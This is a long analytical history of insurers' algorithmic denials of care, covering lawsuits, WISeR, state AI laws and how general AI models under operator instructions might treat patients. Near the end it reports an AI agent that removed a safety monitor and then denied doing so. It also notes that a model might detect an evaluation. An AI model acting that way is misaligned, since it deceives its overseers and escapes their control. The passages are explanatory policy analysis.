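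A sample of all denials gives a very different figure. The inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services sampled Medicare Advantage denials from 2019 and found that 13 percent of the refused prior authorization requests had met Medicare's coverage rules. Both figures can be right if most patients who appeal have strong cases.

The inspector general's 13 percent is not an error rate for nH Predict either, because it covered many insurers and services. The auditors singled out post-acute care as one of the areas where wrongful denials were most likely, so the true rate for patients whose stays UnitedHealth cut short could be well above 13 percent. The auditors calculated that, at 13 percent, insurers would have wrongly refused about 85,000 requests in 2019.

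The surviving claims in *Lokken* don't depend on the 90 percent figure, because UnitedHealth could have broken its promise about who would make coverage decisions even if most of those decisions were right.

### The suits against Humana and Cigna

A class action filed in Kentucky in December 2023 accuses Humana of using nH Predict to deny post-acute care. The Senate subcommittee found less about Humana's use of software than about the other two companies'. The subcommittee's documents did not show how much Humana used predictive technology to deny requests, but the company's policies seemed to give contractors such as naviHealth more freedom to use it than they gave Humana's own staff.

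In 2023, two Cigna members, Suzanne Kisting-Leung and Ayesha Smiley, sued the company over PxDx in federal court in California. According to The Hospitalist, they alleged that Cigna had broken state rules requiring a "thorough, fair, and objective" review of each claim. In March 2025 the judge dismissed part of the case and let the rest proceed.

The Cigna plaintiffs have clearer evidence on who made the decision, since PxDx's developer has said that no doctor or nurse reviewed the claims. In *Lokken*, the plaintiffs still have to show how much a forecast influenced doctors who may have read the file. But a PxDx denial typically leaves a patient with a bill for a few hundred dollars, while a patient who loses nursing home coverage may have to go home before she is ready.

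### Employers accuse UnitedHealth of approving too much

In October 2026 six large employers sued UnitedHealth for paying medical claims too readily. Kraft Heinz, Whirlpool, Ralph Lauren, W.W. Grainger, Aramark and Sterling Jewelers had hired the company to run their self-insured health plans. *Kraft Heinz, Ralph Lauren among large employers suing UnitedHealth* (Emerson, 2026) reports their allegation that UnitedHealth routinely used the plans' money to pay false, fraudulent and inflated claims while collecting undisclosed fees. *Kraft Heinz, others sue UnitedHealth for alleged improper handling of claims* (Goforth, 2026) also reports the suit.

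Two of the employers had made similar accusations against Aetna. Bloomberg Law's *Kraft Panel Sues Aetna for Health Plan Missteps, Claims Data* (2023) describes Kraft Heinz's allegation that Aetna automatically approved improper claims, including thousands of duplicates, without human review. Grainger (2024) alleged in its complaint that Aetna did not give employers' plans the fraud checks it used when its own money was at risk.

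An administrator could have a financial reason to skip fraud reviews when an employer pays the bills. Suppose a $1,000 bill has a 20 percent chance of being fraudulent, and a $50 review would settle the question. An insurer paying the bill itself expects the review to save $200, so the review is worthwhile. If an employer is paying, the administrator bears the $50 cost and the employer gets the $200, so the administrator has little reason to do the review unless their contract shares the savings or the employer can find out what happened. Kraft Heinz and Grainger complained that Aetna had limited their access to the information they needed to check its work.

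The employers' allegations make it harder to say who the operator is. The employer pays for the care, but the administrator runs the software and may choose its settings. If the allegations are true, the system failed the employers even if it served UnitedHealth well. The extra payments would not necessarily help patients, because money spent on a false claim buys no care and can raise the cost of coverage for everyone in the plan.

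## The new laws on algorithmic denial, 2023 to 2026

Since 2023 the federal government and at least a dozen states have restricted how insurers use algorithms to refuse care. Most of the new rules require a qualified person to review any denial on medical grounds. Large insurers say they already do this, so the rules may change little unless regulators can tell whether the reviewer examined the case or only signed the denial. Meanwhile, the federal government has expanded algorithmic review by paying technology companies to check coverage requests in traditional Medicare.

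### Anger at insurers and the pledge of 2025

In December 2024 a gunman killed Brian Thompson, UnitedHealthcare's chief executive, on a New York street. The suspect had railed against the health care industry in an alleged manifesto, according to the Washington Examiner's *UnitedHealthcare to eliminate prior authorization requirement for 30% of services* (2026). Six months later, dozens of insurers promised the Trump administration to make prior authorization less burdensome. Mehmet Oz, who runs the federal Medicare agency, CMS, alluded to the killing at the announcement, saying "There's violence in the streets over these issues."

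The regulation of algorithms began before the killing, though the killing may have led insurers to act faster. CMS had written its rule for Medicare Advantage in 2023, and California had passed its law earlier in 2024.

Nearly seven in ten insured adults call prior authorization a burden, according to KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026). In a July 2025 poll, 24 percent said their insurer had delayed a service, treatment or drug in the past two years. Many people in 1997 feared what their plan would do if they became seriously ill, while the 24 percent were reporting delays they had already experienced, though some may have been short.

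According to Gaynor's *Health Plans Announce Voluntary Commitment on Prior Authorization*, the insurers that signed the pledge cover 260 million people. They promised to require approval for fewer services by 2026 and to adopt a standard electronic request by 2027. A patient who changed plans could keep an existing approval for 90 days. Health Exec's *Insurance industry boasts 11% reduction in prior authorizations since 2025 reform rollout* adds that medical professionals would review every request the insurers did not approve.

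AHIP (2026), the insurers' trade association, projected that the pledge would cut prior authorizations by 6.5 million, or 11 percent, in 2026. Those figures imply a starting total of about 59 million. But KFF counted almost 53 million decisions in Medicare Advantage alone in 2024, so the industry was probably counting only some prior authorizations.

The American Medical Association replied that a physician still completes 39 prior authorization requests a week (Myshko, 2026, *Health plans report 11% reduction in prior authorization*). A year after the pledge, some insurers said they would not carry out all of it, according to KFF Health News. Greg Murphy, a Republican congressman and physician, said that "it has never been this bad for patients."

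In May 2026 UnitedHealthcare said it would end prior authorization for 30 percent of medical services by the end of the year. This was a more modest step than its parent company's 1999 decision to give up most prior approval. UnitedHealthcare's chief executive, Tim Noel, still called prior authorization "an essential safeguard."

An insurer can require approval for fewer services and still deny nearly as many requests. Suppose it receives 1,000 requests and denies 120. It then drops the requirement for services that accounted for 300 of the requests but only three of the denials. It now denies 117 of 700 requests. Doctors have less paperwork, but only three fewer requests are denied, and the denial rate rises from 12 to almost 17 percent. According to Myshko, insurers did concentrate their cuts on services with strong guidelines and consistent use, which they had probably been approving almost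 every time.

### The Medicare Advantage rule and the first published denial rates

Since January 2024, Medicare Advantage plans have had to decide medical necessity according to each patient's circumstances. They may use algorithms, but a physician or another professional with relevant expertise must review the decision, as the Kansas Legislative Research Department explains in *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026). So an insurer can't stop paying for a nursing home on day 17 just because similar patients needed 17 days on average. It can still use the forecast if it also considers how this patient is recovering.

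In November 2024 CMS proposed a further requirement that plans provide services equitably, whether a person or an automated system made the decision. The Trump administration left it out of the final rule the following April.

A separate federal rule made insurers publish some of their results for the first time in 2026. The rule covers Medicare Advantage, Medicaid and the marketplace plans sold through HealthCare.gov. KFF collected the 2025 figures for the largest insurers in each market.

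| Market | Standard requests denied | Urgent requests denied | Appealed standard denials overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage | 12% | 10% | 67% |
| Medicaid managed care | 14% | 12% | 47% |
| Marketplace | 18% | 16% | 43% |

Insurers took a median of about a day to answer a standard request in all three markets, although the law allowed about two weeks.

The overturn rate may be higher in Medicare Advantage because its appeals process is different. If a Medicare Advantage plan upholds its own denial, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer, while patients in the other two markets have to request that review. The inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services has suggested that this leads plans to review first appeals more carefully. If so, automatic referral makes external review more effective without requiring patients to know about it, although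 they still have to file the first appeal.

Insurers can publish the new figures as percentages, without the number of requests, and don't have to break them down by service. A jump like the one the Senate subcommittee found in UnitedHealthcare's denials of post-acute care would still not show in the published numbers.

### How WISeR pays companies for denials

Within days of the insurers' pledge, CMS announced that it would bring more prior authorization to traditional Medicare. Yaver (2026) calls the timing ironic in *Fraud Prevention or Administrative Burden?*. CMS's pilot program, the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model, began on January 1, 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, and CMS plans to run it for six years. It covers services that CMS considers vulnerable to waste or fraud, including steroid injections for back pain, nerve stimulators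 and, in some regions, skin substitutes for chronic wounds.

CMS chose six technology companies to do the reviews and encouraged them to use AI. GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) describes the process:

1. The doctor can ask the company for approval before treating the patient. If the company approves, Medicare will generally pay.
2. If the company refuses, the contractor that processes Medicare's claims will deny the bill. The usual right to appeal then applies.
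3. The doctor can instead treat the patient without asking. The company then reviews the claim before Medicare pays.

Medicare reimburses its ordinary contractors for the cost of their reviews, but it pays the WISeR companies a share of the money it avoids spending. Connecticut's 1991 law barred review companies from paying employees according to how many requests they denied. Under WISeR, the federal government pays the companies themselves on much the same basis.

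CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* bases a company's payment for a refused request on the average Medicare spending on that service in the region. It then applies a discount, the company's payment rate and an adjustment for the accuracy and speed of the company's decisions. According to a lawsuit covered by Courthouse News, the company's share is up to 20 percent of the savings.

CMS has tried to discourage wrong denials. A clinician must review every denial, and CMS audits a sample of decisions. A doctor can resubmit a denied request any number of times at the company's expense. The company gets at most one payment per patient for each service, and gets nothing if it later reverses the denial or the denial is overturned on appeal.

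However, the financial penalty for inaccuracy is small. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, sued CMS for records of the program and obtained several, including a payment guide. According to EFF, a low quality score under the guide reduces payments by only 5 to 10 percent.

Suppose a company earns $150 for each refusal that stands. It refuses 1,000 requests, 200 of them wrongly, and all the refusals stand. It earns $150,000, or $135,000 after the maximum 10 percent reduction. If it had approved those 200 requests, it would have earned $120,000. The reduction makes wrong refusals unprofitable only if they are less than a tenth of the total. Above that share, CMS has to rely on doctors to resubmit or appeal, or on its power to withhold payment and end the company's contract.

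CMS thus has a direct alignment problem with its own contractors. It wants them to refuse wasteful care, but it pays them for refusing any care if the refusal stands. The employers suing UnitedHealth allege the opposite problem, that their administrator gained by paying too many claims.

### WISeR's first year

The program started badly. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026) describes letters that CMS sent to four of the six companies between January and March. Genzeon, in New Jersey, had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter, some for as long as 23 days, although it had agreed to decide within three. Zyter, in Arizona, had sent no decision letters. CMS told Virtix Health, in Washington State, that its "denial patterns" raised questions about whether it was following the program's guidance. The companies that replied mostly blamed a rushed start.

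The records also show that two of the companies denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and that Virtix denied more than it approved. These counts don't show how many patients went without care, since some requests may have lacked documents and doctors could resubmit them. But delay alone can hurt a patient in pain. In April, Washington hospitals reported that approval was taking four to eight weeks for procedures they had previously completed in about two.

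The best evidence on the program's effects comes from a research letter in JAMA by Hannah Neprash of the University of Minnesota and Michael Barnett of Brown University. They compared the six pilot states with the rest of the country through June 2026. Patients in the pilot states received 15 percent fewer steroid injections than trends elsewhere predicted, and nearly 20 percent fewer of the other targeted services. Neprash said the researchers can't yet tell whether patients needed the care they missed (Brown University School of Public Health, *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services*, 2026).

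Levin-Scherz (2026), in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*, gives the changes before statistical adjustment.

| Services | Pilot states | Other states |
|---|---|---|
| Steroid injections | −7% | +14% |
| Other services under WISeR | −22% | −4% |
| Services planned for WISeR but never added | −2% | +5% |

The last row shows use of the services that WISeR left out. It fell slightly in the pilot states relative to other states, but the difference was not statistically significant. If the pilot states had been cutting back on such care for some other reason, use of these services should have fallen sharply too, so WISeR probably caused most of the drop in the services it covered.

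The study covers all patients in the records, including those with private insurance. Unless doctors also changed how they treated patients outside the program, the drop among people in traditional Medicare must have been larger than 15 to 20 percent.

The effect weakened in the second three months. Companies may have cleared their backlogs, which would mean some of the missing care was only late, or doctors may have learned how to get requests approved. Barnett thinks doctors may be adapting quickly. If so, the program could add paperwork while making little difference to who gets care.

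Ohio's data could help show how much review reduces care by deterring requests rather than by refusing them. Innovaccer, the company reviewing requests there, told CMS before the launch that it would approve every request automatically until its software was ready. If the use of targeted services fell in Ohio during that period, refusals can't have been the reason. This would be a rougher test than the sham review in the 1989 New York trial, because Ohio doctors also complained of waiting weeks for answers.

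It is unclear how much AI contributes to this. An anonymous engineer told Think Global Health that the companies' tools perform much like the text-analysis software insurers have used for decades, and that CMS employees make the final decisions. CMS says the companies' own clinicians review each refusal.

Members of both parties in Congress have opposed WISeR but haven't stopped it. In May 2026 GAO found that CMS should have submitted the program to Congress before starting it, which gave opponents a quick way to force a vote on repeal. In July the Senate voted 50 to 46, along party lines, not to take up a repeal resolution from Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat. In June the Republican-led House Appropriations Committee had approved a spending bill that would have defunded the program. That bill stalled, and the temporary spending law that Congress passed instead expires on December 11, 2026.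 Democrats take control of both chambers on January 3, and a House Democratic task force has recommended ending the program.

CMS has delayed two of the planned services, including deep brain stimulation, according to the Georgetown Center on Health Insurance Reforms' *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*. CMS's 2025 planning document listed cancer treatment, MRI scans and air ambulances as possible later additions. A wrong refusal or a long wait would be much more dangerous for patients who need these services than for most people seeking a steroid injection.

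### What the state laws require

The state laws use different combinations of a few provisions. The table classifies the laws using summaries from the Kansas Legislative Research Department, National Law Review's *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (2026), Becker's Payer Issues' *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026* (2026), and *States Continue Efforts to Regulate AI in Healthcare*, a law firm's review by Silverboard, Barrera and Ryan (2026). Other states may have similar provisions that these summaries leave out.

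| Device | Examples |
|---|---|
| AI can't be the sole basis for a denial | California, Arizona, Nebraska, Iowa, Washington |
| A clinician must judge independently | Arizona, Utah, Georgia |
| The tool must take account of the patient's own history | California, Maryland, Alabama, Washington |
| The insurer must disclose that it uses AI | Nebraska, Alabama, Utah |
| Regulators can inspect or audit the tool | California, Maryland, Nebraska, Texas, Washington |
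| The insurer must report or publish denial figures | Maryland, Utah, Washington |
| A professional must check the record before AI lowers a billing code | Indiana |

California's law, SB 1120, took effect in January 2025, and Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas passed theirs later that year. Of the 2026 laws, Washington's took effect in June, Iowa's and Indiana's in July, and Alabama's in October. Georgia's and Utah's take effect on January 1, 2027.

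A law that bans AI as the sole basis for a denial still allows software to recommend one, as long as a person takes part in the decision. Iowa, for example, lets an algorithm do the initial review of a request but requires a qualified reviewer or clinical peer to make any denial. The reviewer's role could be substantial or minimal.

Utah and Georgia try to specify what the human reviewer contributes. In Utah, the reviewer must exercise independent medical judgment and can't rely solely on recommendations "from any other source." Georgia's law, as quoted by Mondaq, forbids AI to "supersede the judgment" of the clinical peer. These rules come closer to what patients want, but a regulator would struggle to prove that a doctor who agreed with the software hadn't thought about the case.

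Texas may have the strictest rule. The Kansas researchers read its law as barring AI from making any medical necessity denials and limiting AI to administrative support and fraud detection. The National Health Law Program's *Federal AI Policy Threatens Prior Authorization Reform* describes it as barring such denials only when no human oversees them. Under the second reading, the Texas law is much like those of the other states.

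Disclosing the use of software can prompt a patient or doctor to ask how the insurer reached a decision. Nebraska requires insurers to disclose it to regulators, doctors and members and on a public website. But a notice that applies to every request doesn't show whether software affected a particular one. Washington's insurers must also give the credentials of the clinician who oversaw each denial, which helps a patient object if the reviewer lacked the right training.

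Audits can reveal more, because a regulator may be able to see things that an insurer would call a trade secret in a lawsuit. In *Lokken*, the court let UnitedHealth withhold nH Predict's source code and data. Texas and Nebraska let their insurance departments inspect automated review systems at any time. Alabama relies more on the insurers, which must certify each year that their tools don't rely on group data, don't discriminate and are regularly checked for accuracy.

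Maryland has the most useful reporting law. Since June 2026, insurers there have had to report their denials every quarter, including the type of service and whether AI or other software contributed. The insurance commissioner can investigate a significant increase in denials. The law is close to what the Senate subcommittee wanted for Medicare Advantage, and it could expose a jump like UnitedHealthcare's within months, whatever caused it. Washington requires insurers to report the percentage of denials that AI aided, which will show how common the practice is but not whether those denials were wrong.

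Indiana's law covers bills instead of requests for treatment. An insurer can't use AI alone to replace a billing code with one that pays less unless a health professional has reviewed the patient's record. Doctors challenged this practice, known as downcoding, in the class actions of the early 2000s. The law also bars doctors from submitting claims prepared by AI until they or a billing professional have checked them.

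### Whether human sign-off changes decisions

Nearly all these laws depend on the person who reviews a denial. In KFF Health News' *Red and Blue States Alike Want To Limit AI in Insurance*, Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, says most of the bills he has seen require someone to sign off on the software's proposal but don't specify how much review is enough. He adds that people tend to get lazy over time and approve whatever the computer suggests.

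Experimental evidence supports that concern. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists rated about 82 percent correctly when the suggestion was right and about 46 percent when it was wrong. Less experienced radiologists did far worse with wrong suggestions. Reading mammograms is a different task from judging insurance requests, but these radiologists had expertise, looked at every image and had no financial reason to agree with the suggestions.

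An insurer's reviewer may have less time and more reason to agree. Cigna's doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each PxDx denial they signed. That would satisfy a rule that required only a doctor's signature, but would violate one that required the doctor to consider the patient's history. A regulator could enforce the stricter rule only if it found out about the practice.

Human review can change decisions when reviewers examine the case. At one administrator in the 1980s, physician advisers received only the doubtful cases and approved about a quarter of them. A doctor who receives hundreds of recommendations a day and has a target for clearing them is unlikely to do the same.

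The laws may also miss some software that affects denials. In a survey by the state insurance regulators' association, 68 percent of companies selling individual coverage were using or exploring AI for prior authorization approvals, compared with 12 percent for denials. But UnitedHealthcare's 2021 test showed that approval tools can affect denials too.

Another gap is that a law covering only AI might not reach Cigna's PxDx, which is essentially a list. Cigna's chief executive told Congress that AI is "never used for a denial," and a spokeswoman said that its process for denying claims "is not powered by AI." California's law also covers algorithms and similar tools. Arizona and Utah avoid the problem by barring sole reliance on any source other than the reviewer's own judgment.

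Several of the state laws took effect only in 2026 or have yet to take effect, so there has been little time to build an enforcement record. The clearest federal example of enforcement is a Labor Department case against a large claims administrator that allegedly denied claims in bulk without judging the medical need for each. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) reports that the department accused the administrator of breaking ERISA's claims rules and its duty to members, and that the settlement created a fund to compensate them. The case didn't necessarily involve AI, but it shows that regulators can act against automatic denials under general rules when they have evidence of how the denials happened.

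A regulator could test sign-off by comparing how many wrong denials an insurer's software recommends with how many the insurer's reviewers catch. Suppose the software recommends 1,000 denials, and an independent audit finds that 130 of those patients met the coverage rules. If the reviewers had approved 120 of the 130, their review would be working well, but if they had approved only five, it would be little more than a formality. The time spent on each case would also help, but it is weaker evidence because a reviewer can leave a file open without reading it.

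### Self-insured plans and the federal challenge to state laws

ERISA probably keeps the new state laws, like those of the 1990s, from protecting workers in self-insured plans. Illinois's 2026 law on downcoding explicitly excludes those plans. Workers in them still have a federal right to a "full and fair review," but as of May 2026 the Labor Department had not explained what that means when software helps decide claims. Employers also have a duty to monitor the companies that run their plans, but KFF reports that members had not yet won a case against an employer for breaching that duty in running a health plan.

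The Trump administration wants to limit state AI laws for everyone else too. In 2025, Republicans in Congress tried and failed to ban state regulation of AI for ten years. That December, President Trump signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and put some federal funding at risk for states with "excessive" regulation. The administration later asked Congress to override "cumbersome" state AI laws but keep general state laws against fraud and consumer harm.

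An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself. Carmel Shachar, a health policy scholar at Harvard Law School, told KFF Health News that the power to override state law generally comes from Congress, and that a challenge to the order would probably succeed. The order could still discourage states from passing or enforcing their laws, since lawsuits are expensive and some states may not want to risk losing the funding.

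Insurers' trade groups argue that a single national policy would be better than different laws in each state, as employers with workers in several states argued in the 1990s. Complying with many laws does cost money. But the argument is stronger when there is a national standard to replace the state laws, and few federal rules deal specifically with AI in coverage decisions outside Medicare Advantage.

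Politicians in both parties have supported regulating insurers' algorithms. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, proposed letting regulators inspect them, and Republican-led Texas and Democratic-led Maryland passed limits. California's Democratic governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 1120 but vetoed a broader bill with more disclosure requirements. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, 63 percent of voters, including majorities across the political spectrum, were very or extremely concerned about AI.

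If Congress overrides state AI laws, the wording of each statute could decide whether it survives. A rule that names AI would be an obvious target. Utah requires a reviewer to exercise independent medical judgment, whether the reviewer is looking at a forecast, a printed manual or a supervisor's advice, so the state could argue that it regulates insurance and not AI. At least 25 states have also told insurers that existing insurance law applies to decisions they make with AI, and that guidance rests on statutes that mostly predate the technology.

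## What carries over to AI systems that serve their deployers

nH Predict and PxDx each did one job. A business can now rent a general AI model and tell it in plain English how to handle insurance requests, refunds or job applications. The business is then in the payer's old position, and the people it decides about are in the patient's. But the model also has a developer, which can limit what the business may ask of it. The closest equivalent in the 1980s was a company that sold review criteria, and an insurer that found those criteria too generous could write stricter ones.

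### What developers let a business instruct

Anthropic and OpenAI each publish the rules they train their models to follow. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which contains Anthropic's rules for its model Claude, distinguishes operators, who build products with Claude, from users, who talk to it. An operator can give Claude a persona, limit it to certain topics or change many of its default behaviors. Claude should usually follow an unexplained instruction if a legitimate business could plausibly have a reason for it. For example, if an airline tells Claude not to discuss the weather, perhaps because customers could take its answer as a forecast of delays, Claude should comply and tell customers who ask about the weather that it can't discuss it.

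An operator gets less benefit of the doubt as the potential harm grows. Askell and colleagues compare the operator to a business owner who takes on a worker from a staffing agency whose code of conduct takes precedence over the owner's instructions. The worker follows reasonable orders but refuses to break the law or seriously injure someone.

Users are entitled to some things that an operator can't override. People who are neither operators nor users are entitled to less. Claude should consider their interests, but it doesn't act for them. If it negotiates on someone's behalf, it should be honest and considerate toward the other side without representing them.

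OpenAI revised its rules, the Model Spec, on October 29, 2026. OpenAI sets the boundaries, businesses direct their applications within them, and users direct the model within the remaining limits, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Most of the rules are defaults that businesses and users can change, as Constantin reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026). One of the five values is care, which includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected and following relevant professional norms. If training instills this value, the model could restore some of the restraint that an insurer loses when it replaces a nurse with software.

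In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds that the order of authority and the "red line" principles are essentially the same in the new version as in the previous one. One of those principles in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) rules out using the models for "targeted or scaled exclusion." OpenAI also promises to explain the important rules behind a model's behavior to users of its own consumer products. It encourages other businesses to do the same but doesn't require it.

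In the 2025 version, OpenAI explained that it allowed businesses so much freedom because it trusted that a business that restricted its users too much would lose out to competitors. Managed care offers some support for this, since insurers loosened review in 1999 partly to attract employers and their workers. But many patients had no other plan to choose. Competition does even less for someone who isn't a customer, such as a job applicant whom an employer's software rejects.

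### How a patient would fare under these rules

An insurer could use a general model, such as Claude, to read each treatment request and recommend approval or refusal. Nobody chats with the model in this setup, so there is no user, and the patient is only the subject of the records it reads. If the records include her letter pleading for an operation, Claude should treat any instructions in it as information, not as orders.

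The insurer tells the model to recommend denying care whenever the chance that the patient needs it is below 0.5. In the invented example from the start of this history, that threshold best served the insurer, while counting all the harm lowered it to 0.125. Anthropic's rules leave room for the model to refuse the instruction if it recognizes serious harm to others. But any single request looks like ordinary insurance work, and the model may never learn what happened to the patient. OpenAI's firm limits probably wouldn't apply if the insurer's standard was legal, unless OpenAI counted the practice as scaled exclusion.

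Deception is an easier case. If the insurer told the model to write that a doctor had read the patient's file when no doctor had, the model could recognize the problem from the instruction, without judging whether the patient needed surgery.

Anthropic also regulates its customers directly. Its *Usage Policy* (2026), in effect since November 12, sets extra requirements for uses with an elevated risk of harm to individuals. In its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), Anthropic said it had clarified those requirements in areas like health and finance. The company monitors for violations and can cut off a customer's access. But the policy is an arrangement between Anthropic and the insurer, so a patient who suspects a violation probably can't enforce it.

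These rules describe what the developers intend, but models can behave differently. OpenAI says its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Model Spec. Constantin notes that a week before the revision, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. Askell and colleagues warn that Claude may not always match the constitution and that some of Anthropic's specialized models don't fully fit it. Insurers can also use software, such as PxDx, that no developer of general-purpose AI controls.

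A regulator could measure how far a model favors its operator by giving it the same cases under different instructions. Suppose independent doctors have already judged 1,000 past requests for treatment. With a neutral instruction, the model recommends refusing 100 of them, 20 wrongly. When the regulator adds a sentence saying that the company needs to cut spending, the model recommends refusing 160, 65 wrongly. The added sentence has produced 60 more refusals, 45 of them for patients who qualified. Nobody could have run this test on a nurse in 1990, because she would have remembered the cases and guessed the purpose. A model may also detect the test, but the regulator can at least use real records and the insurer's real instructions.

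### Proposals for duties to affected people

*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) starts from the economics of delegation, in which a principal hands a task to an agent. A system can fail because its formal objective misses what the principal wanted, or because the principal can't see or verify what the system does. It can also work openly and almost perfectly while serving one group at the expense of another. This last failure is close to what Korinek and Balwit call a lack of social alignment.

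LaCroix concludes that engineering alone can't fix the problem, because people's interests conflict. Institutions have to keep deciding whether a system is aligned enough, for whom and with what tradeoffs, and affected communities need ways to contest those decisions. In LaCroix's example of predictive policing, biased arrest records shape the software's output, and the communities most affected have the least power to correct it.

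LaCroix counts affected people among the principals, but that fits managed care poorly because a patient never delegated anything to her insurer's reviewer. Calling her a principal also doesn't settle how much weight her interests should get or who would enforce them. The laws of the 1990s were more specific, giving her a decision from an outside doctor or 48 hours in the hospital after a birth.

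Legal scholars have approached the problem through the law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) applies it to AI systems that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. Much of the article concerns whether such a system serves the person who set its goal. An agent may know more than the person it acts for, exceed its authority, act disloyally or delegate work to other agents. Kolt argues that the usual remedies may fail because people can't easily interpret these systems' decisions or keep up with their speed and scale.

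Patients in the 1990s objected to the reviewer's loyalty to the payer, so more loyalty to the principal would not have helped them. Kolt also calls for new technical and legal infrastructure to support "inclusivity, visibility, and liability." Maryland's reports on denials provide a form of visibility, and Texas tried liability in 1997. Inclusivity would help a patient only if it meant giving weight to people other than the system's user.

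Under agency law, a human agent who wrongs an outsider is generally liable even if the principal ordered the act. The court in *Wickline* took a similar view of doctors who give in to a payer. By analogy, a model that reviews care should still have some obligations to the patient, even though an insurer deployed it.

But a model has no money to pay damages and no license to lose, so any such duty has to fall on a company. Liability would make an operator, like an insurer, less ready to refuse, and would give a developer a reason to police operators. For most people with employer coverage, ERISA could block liability for either company. It protected the outside review firm in *Corcoran*, and it might also protect a developer whose model made the same kind of decision.

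### Whether a tool should simply obey its operator

There is a good case for leaving this to the law. A legislature can weigh higher premiums against refused treatments and answer to voters for the result, while an AI company has no mandate to decide how strict health insurance should be. An insurer also can't blame its software if the software follows the insurer's instructions exactly. And a model that overrode its instructions to help patients might approve treatments that help almost no one.

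OpenAI makes a related argument in the new Model Spec. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI warns that a model that privately decides what people really want, or "what future society should choose," substitutes its own judgment for theirs. OpenAI says the model should point out overlooked consequences and let people decide.

The history of managed care supports relying on law more than on companies' promises. Laws on minimum maternity stays and external review have lasted for decades. Cigna returned to a form of downcoding after its settlement promises expired, and some insurers that signed the 2025 pledge have said they won't carry out all of it. AI developers' rules are also voluntary, and developers can change them at any time. In October OpenAI began letting users override its rule on controlling side effects, which neither businesses nor users could override before. Mowshowitz regretted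 the change, though it may make little practical difference.

The argument's weakness is that it assumes the law works. Most people in employer plans still can't recover damages for a wrongful denial. In the Australian case, the government itself was the operator that broke the law.

People inside an organization can also resist in ways that obedient software can't. Some nurses in the 1980s coached doctors on how to get a request approved. The Dutch tax office ignored Sandra Palmen's advice, but the advice became evidence of what officials had known.

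A reasonable middle position is for a model to apply an insurer's lawful standard, even a strict one, but refuse to break the law or mislead anyone. It should also tell the operator when a denial seems wrong under the insurer's own criteria. Both developers' rules roughly support this position, and it doesn't require a model to decide how much care society should pay for. It would catch mistakes that the insurer wants to avoid, but it wouldn't help a patient whose insurer has deliberately chosen too strict a standard.

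### What happens when a review costs ten cents

Insurers once did not review many requests because reviewing them cost too much. If a review costs $10 and the reviewer refuses 1 percent of requests, the insurer spends $1,000 on reviews for each refusal, so review pays for itself only if the average refusal saves at least that much. If a review costs 10 cents, the average refusal has to save only $10.

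In general, the smallest saving per refusal that covers the cost is

minimum saving = cost of one review / share of requests refused

UnitedHealth faced this calculation when it gave up most prior approval in 1999. The same formula gives the share of requests an insurer must refuse before review breaks even.

| Saved by each refusal | Refusals needed at $10 a review | Refusals needed at 10 cents a review |
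|---|---|---|
| $40 | 25% | 0.25% |
| $200 | 5% | 0.05% |
| $1,000 | 1% | 0.01% |
| $5,000 | 0.2% | 0.002% |

Cheap review matters most for small bills. If reviewing a $40 test cost $10, an insurer would have to refuse a quarter of the tests to break even, and would probably pay for them all without review. At 10 cents a review, it saves money by checking every test, even if it refuses only one in 200. Cigna's PxDx already worked this way for nerve tests. If the prospect of review also deters some requests, the insurer needs even fewer refusals to break even.

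The restraint that review costs imposed in 1999 did not come from concern for patients' welfare, so it can disappear when those costs fall, even if insurers care about patients as much as before. A retailer that refunds $15 purchases without question because investigating them would cost more may likewise start refusing some refunds once a model can investigate for pennies.

State laws that require a clinician to review denials restore some of this cost. Suppose a clinician costs $180 an hour and spends ten minutes on each refusal the software recommends. That adds $30 to the $10 the insurer spends on screening for each refusal, so it loses $15 by refusing a $25 bill. If the clinician signs in 1.2 seconds, as Cigna's doctors did on average, the review costs 6 cents and the insurer gains almost $15 on the same bill. A rule that makes someone read the file therefore discourages refusals of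 small claims even if the reader never disagrees with the software.

Low costs could also make review more accurate. An insurer that refuses 10,000 requests could have a second model check them all for $1,000. But if the check found 500 wrongful refusals of $300 treatments, correcting them would cost the insurer $150,000. The price of checking is no longer much of an excuse for leaving mistakes in place, but the insurer still needs an incentive to correct them.

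### Uniform decisions and written records

Reviewers in the 1980s judged cases differently, so a patient whom one nurse would have refused might reach another who approved. A model given the same instructions treats similar cases much more consistently. That is fairer in one way, but a single misreading of a rule can affect every patient the rule covers. If many insurers use the same model, they may all make the same mistake, and then changing plans won't help. An insurer can, however, correct the mistake for all its patients at once, which is hard to do with 500 nurses.

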